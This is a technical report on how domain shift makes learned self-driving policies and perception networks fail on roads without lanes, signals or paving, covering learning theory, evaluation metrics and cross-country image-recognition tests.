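# Domain shift and the failure of learned self-driving on roads without lanes, signals or paving

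## Roads, driving policies and domain shift

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle with little or no human help, using cameras and other sensors to observe the road. Most current systems use machine learning. Engineers train neural networks on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving instead of writing rules for each situation by hand. The recordings come mainly from paved roads with painted lanes, signs and traffic lights, but much of the world's driving takes place on village roads and dirt tracks, in cities where drivers ignore lane markings, and in freight yards and open-pit mines. *Domain shift*, or "distribution shift", is a difference between the conditions a learned system meets and those in its training data. This report is about how domain shift affects driving when the road itself is different.

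### The same drive on two roads

Suppose a car has to go two kilometres to a clinic. In a city, it drives along a paved street between a broken white line and a kerb, which together fix its position across the road to within a few tens of centimetres. The kerb also shows where the drivable surface ends. A traffic light at the crossroads controls who goes first. The cars ahead keep to their lanes and stop at red lights, so a driver can guess fairly well where each will be in three seconds.

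If the clinic is in a village, the road to it might be gravel, five metres wide, with no centre line and a packed-earth shoulder that slopes into a ditch. Where the car should drive depends on potholes and oncoming traffic. The junction has no sign, so drivers decide who goes first by speed, vehicle size and gesture. The shoulder is firm in one spot and soft ten metres further on. A motorcycle approaches on the car's side of the road, and people walk in the roadway because there is nowhere else to walk.

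A city street makes clear where to position the car across the road, who has right of way, where the drivable surface ends and how other road users are likely to behave. On a village road, the driver has to work these out from the scene.

A *structured road* is a paved road with visible lane markings, defined edges, signs or signals, and traffic that mostly follows the rules. An *unstructured road* is a road or driving area that lacks some or all of these. The word "structured" usually carries further assumptions. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), who introduced *IDD*, a collection of labelled images from Indian roads, identify two that earlier image collections relied on: that there are only a few, well-defined types of road user, and that there is little variation in how things look.

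### From sensors to steering

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of four stages. Perception turns camera images and laser-scanner (lidar) readings into a description of the scene, including vehicles, people, lane lines and free space. Prediction estimates where the moving things will go over the next few seconds. Planning, carried out by the *planner*, chooses the vehicle's own path. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. The design is attractive because engineers can build and check each stage separately, but errors in one stage can carry over to the next. If perception labels a muddy verge as road, the planner treats the verge as drivable, because it works from the description and not from the image.

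An *end-to-end system* is trained as a whole, from sensor data to planned path. Early versions mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle. Current ones can still represent lanes, because they usually keep some internal structure, such as a top-down view of the scene or a set of lane and object descriptions. Training adjusts that structure to improve the final plan.

A *driving policy* is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into a path or control commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common forms of output: a list of waypoints, which are positions (x, y) that the vehicle should reach at set moments, or a direct command of steering angle, throttle and brake. A *vision-language-action model* is a large model that takes images and text and produces either form, sometimes with a written rationale.

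Two methods of training a policy dominate. *Imitation learning* fits the policy to recorded human driving. For each recorded moment, the network proposes a path, and training reduces the distance between that path and the one the human took. One widely used source of recordings is nuPlan, introduced in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a simulator. Recording ordinary driving costs less than staging dangerous trials. But each recording shows one driver's choice on one occasion, and few recordings show a driver getting back on course, because competent drivers seldom leave it. As Guan and colleagues explain, a policy that strays a little enters situations that are scarce in its data, makes worse choices, and strays further.

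*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn a reward for progress and safety. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use an unusually plain reward. At each time step t the policy receives

r_t = RC_t × (p_1 × p_2 × …) − T

where RC_t is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for a lesser fault such as speeding. T is a penalty for a collision or for running a red light, either of which also ends the run, so that no further reward can accrue. The policy makes its own mistakes and meets their consequences, which gives it the practice in recovery that recordings lack. It gets that practice only on the roads that the simulator contains: in this case nuPlan's four cities and the towns of CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving.

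### Where lanes enter

Lanes come into such systems at nearly every point, often where nobody would think to look for them.

Training labels also contain assumptions about roads. Perception networks learn from scenes in which people or software have marked what each thing is, and a network that has learned "lane line" as a category has nothing to apply it to on gravel. Labels can also assume that drivers obey signals. nuPlan's software infers the state of traffic lights from the movement of traffic, not from camera images. It counts a light as green where vehicles move through the junction in the direction the light controls, and as red where they slow or stand before it. This method is sensible in Boston, but it would produce false labels in a town where drivers treat red lights as optional.

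Many self-driving systems rely on an *HD map*, a detailed stored map of lanes, edges, crossings and signals. Human annotators drew the lanes, car parks, crosswalks and stop lines in the nuPlan map. Such maps are hard to draw and keep current where the roads keep changing. In *UnsDrive*, a study of driving in open-pit mines, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) note that digging and dumping repeatedly alter the layout of the haul roads.

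Many planners also receive their route as a series of lanes, which is far more exact than the list of streets a phone's navigation gives. The nuPlan map is a graph whose nodes are segments of lane centreline, and a search algorithm picks a chain of them leading to the goal. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) measured how much that chain helps. A simple network that received only the car's present motion scored 69 out of 100 for matching human paths. With the centreline added, and still no information about other traffic, it scored 85. Three more elaborate learned planners, with richer descriptions of the scene, scored between 64 and 83. Much of what looks like skill at reading a road may therefore be skill at following a centreline supplied by the map.

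Jaeger and colleagues found the same dependence. Their policy received a top-down image with separate layers for road surface, lane markings and intended route, and it seemed to steer mostly by the route layer. When they drew the route only inside junctions, the policy began to choose its own lane but sometimes took the wrong turn.

The reward itself can depend on lanes. One of the factors p in the formula above falls from 1 on the lane's centreline to 0 on the lane marking. Without it, the policy still learned to drive, but the researchers write that it "does not know about the concept of lanes", and it used any drivable surface. That looks unnatural on a street but is roughly what a driver should do on the road to the village clinic, though nobody tested the policy on such a road. Another factor drops to 0 whenever the car is on the side meant for oncoming traffic, so the policy gets no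 reward while the car is on that side to avoid a pothole.

Finally, a policy's assumptions about other road users also depend on lanes. In nuPlan's interactive mode, the simulated cars follow the centreline of their lane and adjust only their speed, so they never squeeze between two other cars. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle does, because their behaviour proved hard to model.

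### Four kinds of missing structure

"Unstructured" runs together four absences that burden a driving system in different ways.

| What is missing | An example | What the driver or system must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | A city street just after resurfacing | Where to sit across the width, and how many vehicles fit side by side |
| Signals and signs | A paved rural crossroads with nothing posted | Who goes first, and what speed is safe |
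| Paving | A graded gravel road with signposts | Where the usable surface ends, and whether it will bear the vehicle |
| Traffic that keeps to lanes | A painted six-lane avenue where motorcycles fill every gap | Where each neighbour will go next |

Unpaved roads nearly always lack lane markings, because paint needs a hard surface. Otherwise, a road can lack one of the four items in the table and have the rest. The Indian roads that Varma and colleagues photographed often have markings, but traffic may form lanes that don't match them, and the muddy roadside is partly drivable. The mine roads in *UnsDrive* have no lane markings or kerbs, but the trucks on them work under the site's operating rules. Success on one of these kinds of road is little evidence of success on the other. Most published tests use neither kind and instead move a system from one marked and mapped city to another, where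 junction shapes, crowding and local habits differ but all four items remain largely in place.

### Domain shift and rare events

A *domain* is a set of driving conditions (place, road type, traffic, weather, sensors) treated as one source of data. Write x for what the system observes and y for the correct answer, which may be a label or an action. Training data then follow some joint probability distribution p_S(x, y), and the data met in use follow another, p_T(x, y). Domain shift means that the two differ. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a study of video recognition, gives the usual breakdown:

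- Covariate shift: the observations change while the right answer to each stays the same. A network that learned from daytime images and then works at night is the stock example.
- Concept shift: the same observation now calls for a different answer. A gap beside a stopped bus is space to leave alone in one city and space to fill in another.
- Prior shift: the answers occur in different proportions, as when motorcycles outnumber cars.

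*Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that most research on domain shift has dealt with changes of weather, light and sensor, and less with changes of location, traffic regulations and social norms. Moving from a city street to a village road changes the last three at once. Theoretical work gives bounds on the error a given shift can cause, under certain assumptions.

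Domain shift differs from a rare event. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, separate a novel object in a familiar scene, such as an unfamiliar animal in front of the car, from a change that affects the whole input, such as fog or an unfamiliar location. An escaped cow on a marked street in Munich is a rare event, because the lane lines and kerb are still there and the cow will soon be gone. On the village road, something unfamiliar is in every frame, so the system has no familiar stretch on which to recover. Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases relative to the training data, so a condition stops being one when enough examples of it are added. Their example is the traffic jam, which one earlier scheme classed as an anomaly, although the automated systems of BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams.

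The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a maker says its automated system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the design domain as a region within the space of all possible inputs, and the trained model as an imperfect copy of that region. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain, while a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside it, though the model may never have learned it. Safety claims do not apply outside the design domain, and a system does not automatically detect that it has left it. The problem is worse with *driver assistance*, meaning features such as lane keeping and emergency braking that help a human driver who remains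 responsible, because the driver may take the car down any road.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* compares a system's planned paths with a recording of a human driver, and the plans never affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it meets next, in simulation or on a road. Suppose a planner drifts ten centimetres towards the ditch each second. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path before every new plan, so the error stays small, but in a closed-loop test the drift adds up until the car is in the ditch.

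Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner and colleagues found that an old rule-based planner, which follows the centreline and keeps its distance from the car ahead, scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 76 or 77 in closed loop. Their simple network, which used the centreline and motion history, scored 86 in open loop but between 50 and 54 in closed loop, where its small errors accumulated until it left the road. Zeng and colleagues argue that open-loop tests are even weaker in mines, because there is less structure to keep a plan from drifting.

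Closed-loop simulation also involves compromises in how it models other traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a test built from recorded traffic, other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly, so they move realistically but never respond to the car. Simulated cars do respond, but may do so in ways no real driver would. On nuPlan, the recorded human drive itself scores 94 when the other traffic is replayed and 80 when it is simulated.

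A test is *zero-shot* when the system has had no training data from the new domain.

### Measures

*Mean intersection over union* (mIoU) measures how well a network labels an image pixel by pixel. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator assigned to that class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. The mIoU is the average of these scores. For example, an image has 50 pixels of road and 50 of verge, and the network labels 60 pixels as road, of which 45 are road and 15 are verge. The score for road is 45 / (50 + 60 − 45) = 45/65, or 69%. The score for verge is 35 / (50 + 40 − 35) = 35/55, or 64%. The mIoU is 66%, although the network labelled 80 of the 100 pixels correctly. The mIoU does not show whether the 15 verge pixels mislabelled as road were firm earth or a ditch.

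*Average path error*, called average displacement error in papers, is the mean distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions at matching moments. Errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres after one, two and three seconds give an average of 0.6. Direction does not affect the result, so an error of 0.6 metres towards a pedestrian counts the same as one towards the middle of an empty road.

*Collision rate* is the share of test runs that end in a collision. Some studies count only collisions that were the tested vehicle's fault, and others report the share of runs without a collision. In an open-loop test, a "collision" means only that the planned path crosses another road user's recorded position.

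The *closed-loop score* combines several measures of driving into a number from 0 to 100. nuPlan's version takes a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), then multiplies it by a factor for each of four conditions: no at-fault collision, staying inside the drivable area, keeping to the proper driving direction, and making progress. Failing any condition outright sets the score to zero, and a lesser collision or direction fault halves it. A car that meets every condition but covers only 60% of the expected distance gets 100 × (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 87.5. If it also briefly drives on the wrong side of the road, its score may drop to about 44. CARLA's *driving score* similarly multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

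Those conditions are written for a particular kind of road. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed real human driving from four German cities and San Francisco, in scenes crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. Under nuPlan's default limits the human drivers scored about 65, mostly because the rules penalised safe manoeuvres. When the researchers relaxed several limits, including the distance a car may stray outside the drivable area, which went from 0.3 to 3 metres, the same driving scored about 90. All of those scenes had lane maps. On a road with no lanes to map, there is no driving direction to check, and somebody must first decide where the drivable area ends.

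## Why theory expects a learned driver to fail in a new domain

A driving policy trained on city streets may fail on a gravel road because the right action there is different, or because its training data contain nothing like that road. It may also fail because small steering errors accumulate, or because it relies on something the gravel road lacks, such as a painted line. Theorists have studied all of these causes, but mostly not for roads, and driving appears in their work as an illustration or a video-game test. None of the theorems is specific to roads without markings, so applying them there requires checking which of their assumptions still hold.

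### What changes between domains

The distribution p(x, y) of observations x and correct answers y is the product of p(x), how often each observation occurs, and p(y | x), which answer is right for it. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). For example, a drainage ditch in red earth looks different from one beside asphalt, but a car should stay out of both. The policy goes wrong only if it doesn't recognise the ditch, and labelled pictures of ditches from any place with red earth would help.

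Prior shift, a change in how often each answer occurs, can make a confident guess unreliable. Suppose a distant shape could be a bicycle or a motorcycle, and both produce that shape equally often. If bicycles outnumber motorcycles nine to one in the training data, the best guess is "bicycle", with 90% confidence. In a city with the opposite ratio, that guess is wrong nine times in ten. Engineers who know the new frequencies can correct for this by reweighting the network's probabilities, without labeling new data.

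Concept shift is harder to repair. In one region, a flat dirt shoulder is compacted earth that drivers pull onto to let lorries pass, while in another it is a thin crust over a drainage channel. The two may look the same in a photograph, so labels from the first region are wrong in the second, and adding more of them only makes the policy more confident in the wrong answer. How much the labels conflict depends on what the policy can observe. A soil map or the wheel tracks of other vehicles might be enough to tell the two shoulders apart.

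A move from a city street to a village road mixes all three kinds of shift. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), meaningful prediction in the new domain requires some assumption about the kind of shift. The paper also reports that critics have found the two most popular assumptions, pure covariate shift and pure prior shift, too narrow for common tasks.

It may be impossible to say which kind of shift has occurred with gravel. If the old domain contains no gravel, it has no right answer for gravel to compare with the new one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value. Their replacement pairs old observations with similar new ones and compares the answers within each pair, so a paved shoulder might be compared with a gravel verge. Engineers can estimate the new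 measure from labelled samples of both domains, but the result depends on how they measure similarity between images. Chen and Xia tested it on enzymes, coloured digits and a standard set of images in several artistic styles, but not on roads.

### A bound on error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that much later work builds on. Call the training domain the source, S, and the new domain the target, T. Let h be a trained classifier that labels patches of ground as drivable or not. Then

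ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

where ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates in the target and the source. (A further term, for sampling error, shrinks as the number of images grows.)

Any two classifiers from the family that the engineers are choosing from disagree on some share of the patches in the source and some share in the target. The distance d is the largest gap between those two shares over all such pairs, and it is half of the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues define.

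The joint error λ is the error rate of h* in the source domain plus its error rate in the target domain, where h* is the classifier for which this sum is lowest.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong in the target only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most d. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, d and the joint error ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). With a source error of 0.02, a distance of 0.10 and a joint error of 0.03, the target error is at most 0.15.

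Engineers can estimate d roughly from unlabelled images by training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart, then subtracting the sum of its two error rates from 1. If the classifier does no better than chance, each error rate is a half and the estimate is 0. Gravel tracks are easy to tell from marked streets, and a classifier that mislabelled 5% of each would give an estimate of 0.9. Engineers would then learn almost nothing from the bound, because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

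The joint error, λ, grows when the right answer for the same input changes between domains. Suppose dirt shoulders make up 20% of the patches in two regions and look identical in both, but are drivable only in the first. Everything else is the same, so d is 0. Any classifier that gets a given shoulder right in one region gets it wrong in the other, so λ is 0.2. A classifier with no errors in the first region will be wrong on 20% of patches in the second, which is the most the bound permits. Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences between labelling rules to be small in practice. That expectation is less safe for roads than for their examples, such as spam filtering and sorting reviews by sentiment, where people in both domains mostly agree on the answers.

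Many engineers have tried to reduce d by training networks whose internal features have the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a small example how this can backfire. The observations are numbers, spread between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The right answer is "yes" in the upper half of the source range and in the lower half of the target range, so the rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either domain. Shifting both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the domains look identical, but their answers then contradict each other at every point, so the two error rates of any classifier add up to 1. A driving network could make a similar mistake if it represented a kerb and the edge of a graded gravel strip as the same feature,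 although a wheel can safely cross only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that matched features cause errors when the correct labels occur in different proportions in the two domains. If motorcycles are 10% of road users in one city and 60% in another, a network with matched features must classify the same share of road users as motorcycles in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 50 percentage points.

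The bound of Ben-David and colleagues covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas a driving policy outputs a steering angle or a list of positions. Chen and Xia's newer bound also covers continuous outputs, provided that neither the model's output nor the penalty for error changes too abruptly. Measuring the λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound requires labelled data from the new domain, and with that data it would be simpler to test the classifier directly.

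### Small errors that accumulate

These bounds treat each observation as a separate draw from a fixed distribution. In a moving car, each action affects what the camera shows next, so one small error can lead to others.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a drive has T steps and every wrong action costs 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step, measured on states from the human's own driving. The argument has three steps:

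1. The chance that the policy departs from the human's choices at some point is at most the sum of the error rates at all the steps, which is Tε.
2. In the worst case it never recovers, and it pays for every remaining step. That is at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be only Tε. The table compares the two for a drive of 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The middle column is for a policy that never recovers from an error and is equally likely to make its first one at any step.

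| Error rate per step | Errors have no after-effects (Tε) | No recovery, risk spread evenly | Worst case (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the worst case is possible, but it requires all the risk of error to fall on the first step. If the error rate averages 0.001 over 100 steps, the driver then has a 10% chance of making an error on the first step and being penalized on all 100.

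How close real driving comes to this depends on how easily a car can recover. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself then has a total cost of at most uTε. If u is 5 and the error rate is 0.001, the total cost over 100 steps is at most 0.5. On a street with lane lines and a kerb, a driver who has drifted half a metre can see and correct the mistake within a second or two. Beside a soft shoulder and a ditch, one wrong action can end the drive, and u may be nearly as large as T.

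Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to train a policy on the states it reaches itself. The policy drives while a human records the right action at each moment, and engineers then retrain the policy on all the data collected so far. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that in a car-racing game, ordinary imitation led to three or four failures per lap, however much data it had, while DAgger quickly brought this close to zero with the same number of human examples. But the corrections cover only the places where the policy has driven, so a policy trained on a race track or city streets gets no examples of how to recover from a gravel shoulder. DAgger is also hard to apply to large sets of recorded driving because, as Canevaro and colleagues note, the human drivers are no longer available to give corrections.

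The error rate ε in the quadratic bound comes from the training domain. In a new domain, the policy may have a higher error rate from the first step, before any drift. If domain shift raises ε from 0.001 to 0.01, the worst case over 100 steps goes from 10 wrong actions to all 100. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, separate the shift caused by a policy's own errors from the shift caused by an uncertain environment. In their drone controller, a modified form of imitation learning handles the policy's errors, and an adaptive controller handles the environment.

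Recent theory is more pessimistic about steering because steering angles are continuous. The quadratic bound suits choices from a short list, such as "left" or "right", for which a suitable training method can sometimes remove the growth altogether. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a policy with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even without domain shift and in a stable system, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away quickly. The result applies to policies that are deterministic, always giving the same action for the same state, and smooth, so that the action changes gradually as the state changes. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in general.

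Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this failure in stable systems. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better, as did policies that generate actions by a random process called diffusion. Ordinary imitation is also enough if the human's recorded paths vary enough and the human's driving keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends planning several actions at once and recording deliberately varied driving. Recordings of competent drivers on marked roads contain little such variation.

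### Shortcuts and false causes

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the positions change.

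In a larger case, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays at several hospitals did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate.

A policy trained on structured roads can learn a similar shortcut. A car has to stay on free space, meaning unobstructed ground that can bear its weight. On a marked street, the lane lines, the route line drawn from the map and the free space almost always run in the same direction. A policy that follows the line will therefore steer almost identically to one that looks for free space, both in training and in tests on similar streets. Training on recordings of ordinary street driving does little to favor either policy, and the line is easier to detect. But a policy that learns to follow the line has no line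 to follow on a gravel road. The top-down policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained fits the description of a line-following policy because it steered mostly by its route layer, though this does not prove that camera-based systems do the same.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied a related failure, in which a policy mistakes an effect of the driver's action for its cause. Their illustration is a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for more than an instant, so in the recordings a lit lamp is an excellent predictor of braking. A policy can score well by braking only when the lamp is lit. When it drives the car itself the lamp is off, so it never starts to brake. Hide the dashboard, and the policy has to learn from the pedestrian in the road. *Learning Optimal and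 Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same case as one of a hidden common cause: the hazard makes the driver brake and, through the braking, turns on the lamp.

Extra information can therefore make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, in which one policy received the car's recent path as an extra input. It matched held-out recordings better than a policy without that input, so an open-loop test would have favored it. When it drove, however, it covered only 54% of the other policy's distance and needed human intervention more than twice as often. It also collided more, although the collision counts varied widely.

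In principle, the remedy is to find out what causes the human's actions. If someone switches the lamp on by hand, the driver does not brake, which shows that the lamp does not cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues argue that only a policy that relies on true causes will keep working under any shift in what it observes.

Lane lines are a harder case than the dashboard lamp, because on a marked street they are one of the causes of where people drive. If a line were moved half a metre, most drivers would move too. A policy could model the causes of street driving correctly and still include nothing about gravel, where people steer by potholes, ruts and oncoming traffic. Removing false causes from a policy would therefore help with worn or misleading paint, but would not by itself teach it to drive where there was never any paint.

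### How much the theory predicts

None of these results rules out a policy that does well in a new domain. The bounds are upper limits, and an upper limit of 1 on an error rate holds even for a flawless policy. A policy trained only on streets might drive well on a gravel road without contradicting any theorem. The results on shortcuts show that training data can leave the choice of rule open, but only tests can show how often a network learns the bad one and how many crashes follow.

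Broad training data also weaken the case for failure. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a bound for a policy trained on several domains and used in one it has never met:

error in the new domain ≤ weighted average of the errors in the training domains + L × W

Here W is the distance between the new domain and a weighted mixture of the training domains, and L is a constant that limits how sharply the penalty can change. A gravel road in Kenya is far from any mixture of Boston and Las Vegas, but it may be close to a mixture that includes farm tracks in Brazil and forest roads in Finland, even if no training image comes from Kenya.

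Some evidence from robot arms supports this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared three methods of training arms to pick up and place objects, which worked about equally well under familiar conditions. With new objects or new starting positions, success fell sharply for a policy trained only on real demonstrations, less when researchers added simulated variation, and least when they also trained the policy in simulation by reinforcement learning. A robot arm on a table encounters far less variety than a car, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to driving.

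Variety in the training data matters more here than volume. Another million hours from Las Vegas would do little to make the data more like a gravel road. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a data set grows, because the same accidental patterns persist in it. Data sets were much smaller then, but the reasoning does not depend on size. For a policy to learn the difference between lane lines and free space, the data must include roads where the two do not coincide. Variety does not resolve a true conflict, however. If identical-looking shoulders are firm in one region and soft in another, training on both gives the policy an average answer unless it receives information that distinguishes them.

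A policy could be designed to detect when a scene is unfamiliar. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on the same recordings and treated disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. This method detects some shifts, but networks that have all learned the same shortcut may agree on a wrong action.

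*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers the case where none of the states met in use appeared in training. Even unlimited recordings from the old domain then fail to determine the right action in the new one. The paper gives a method with guarantees. It drives with one policy that fits the training recordings and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that fit equally well would act differently. Choosing that set requires recordings of what human drivers saw in the new domain, such as dashcam footage, but not of how they steered.

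The guarantee is that the car will rarely stop in the old domain and, in the new one, will drive almost as well as the human until it stops. It does not penalize stopping, which could be dangerous on a narrow road with lorries behind. It also does not require any progress in the new domain, so a car that stopped wherever the asphalt ended would satisfy both conditions.

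## Image recognition tested across countries

Many researchers test recognition separately from planning. They train a network on images from one country and score it on images from another. No vehicle moves in these tests, and the network only has to name what is in the scene.

### The Indian Driving Dataset

Varma and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018 with IDD, their collection of images from Indian roads. They filmed 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, covering highways, single-lane roads and double-lane roads in urban and rural areas. Annotators outlined the objects and surfaces in 10,004 frames, using 34 labels.

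IDD uses three of those labels for flat ground: road, roadside that is drivable but unsafe, and ground that is not drivable. It separates them because Indian roads often lack a clear edge, and mud may cover the road itself. In Cityscapes, a popular collection of about 5,000 images from Germany and neighbouring countries, a barrier or pavement usually runs along each side of the road. IDD also labels auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards, which Cityscapes does not.

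The researchers trained one network on each collection, using the same design, and tested both networks on both sets of images. They counted 16 labels that the collections share. The table gives the intersection over union, in per cent, for some of these.

| | Trained on Cityscapes, tested on Cityscapes | Trained on Cityscapes, tested on IDD | Trained on IDD, tested on IDD | Trained on IDD, tested on Cityscapes |
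|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 72 | 92 | 81 |
| Person | 81 | 30 | 73 | 74 |
| Car | 94 | 58 | 89 | 85 |
| Truck | 56 | 30 | 79 | 16 |
| Bus | 78 | 19 | 78 | 17 |
| Bicycle | 76 | 10 | 42 | 55 |
| Building | 92 | 32 | 75 | 77 |
| Mean of all 16 (mIoU) | 76 | 34 | 70 | 49 |

The Cityscapes network lost more than half its score in India. Its typical mistake with roads was to label flat ground beside the road as road, whether or not that ground was safe to drive on. Heavy shadows and low light also made its labels much worse. The network trained on IDD picked out drivable muddy ground, but it often confused drivable ground, undrivable ground and vegetation with one another.

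Varma and colleagues also tested a network trained on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage. It scored 60% on BDD100K and 32% on IDD, but for road alone it fell only from 95% to 83%. The variety in BDD100K, which includes night and rain, may have helped. The 32% average is less reliable because the network scored exactly zero in five categories (pavements, walls, fences, traffic signs and traffic lights), which looks more like a fault in matching the labels than an effect of Indian roads.

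It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from unstructured roads, because the scores do not separate IDD's rural roads and muddy verges from its city streets. None of the 16 classes is a lane marking, so the test also does not measure how well networks that draw lane maps would perform.

### Why the Cityscapes network lost more

Part of the difference between the two networks comes from the test images, because IDD is harder even for a network trained on it. Testing both networks on the same images is a fairer comparison. For road, the network trained on IDD scores 20 points higher than the other on IDD images (92 against 72), and the network trained on Cityscapes scores 17 points higher on Cityscapes images (98 against 81), so the asymmetry almost disappears. Across all 16 classes, the gaps are 36 points on IDD and 27 on Cityscapes, so some asymmetry remains unexplained.

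IDD has twice as many images as Cityscapes and, for most kinds of vehicle, five to ten times as many labelled pixels. It may also cover more of what appears on roads in other countries, because Indian streets contain cars and pedestrians, as German ones do, along with much that German streets lack. The scores partly support this. The network trained on IDD recognised people, cars and buildings about as well in Cityscapes as in IDD, but its scores for trucks and buses fell by about 60 points, so the many examples of Indian trucks apparently did little to help it recognise German ones.

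Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2026) tested the idea of coverage directly in *BhopalMLS*, a study of laser scans. They carried a scanner through a crowded market district of Bhopal, on foot and on a slow two-wheeler, and recorded 1.2 billion points along about 10 kilometres of road. They used the scans to train and test two foundation models, Utonia and Concerto. A *foundation model* is a large network that learns from broad data before engineers train it for a particular task. The table shows Utonia's mIoU, in per cent. Each row counts only the classes that Bhopal and the other collection share.

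| Other collection | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on Bhopal | Trained on Bhopal, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto-3D (Canada) | 88 | 52 | 77 |
| Paris-Lille-3D (France) | 85 | 27 | 56 |
| SemanticKITTI (Germany) | 77 | 36 | 40 |
| Ke-MLS (India) | 67 | 34 | 57 |

Training on Bhopal transferred better than the reverse in every pair, for both models. The last row shows that a network can fail even within one country. A network trained on Ke-MLS, which comes from a greener, semi-urban part of India, lost half its score when tested in the Bhopal market.

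To find the cause, Chauhan and colleagues retrained Utonia on four cut-down versions of the Bhopal data, each with the same number of labelled points:

- A random sample served as the control.
- A version with only the most regular streets did as well as the control on the other collections.
- A version with only the commonest subtype of each class, so that every vehicle was a two-wheeler, did 13 points worse on average.
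- A version that was the same except that every vehicle was a car recovered 7.5 of those 13 points. The score for vehicles rose from between 4% and 14% to between 70% and 95%.

The Bhopal data therefore transfer well largely because they include cars along with everything else, which supports the argument that variety in training data matters more than volume. The researchers also conclude that foreign data transfer badly because they lack auto-rickshaws and hand-carts. That is plausible, but the retraining did not test it, since all four versions came from Bhopal.

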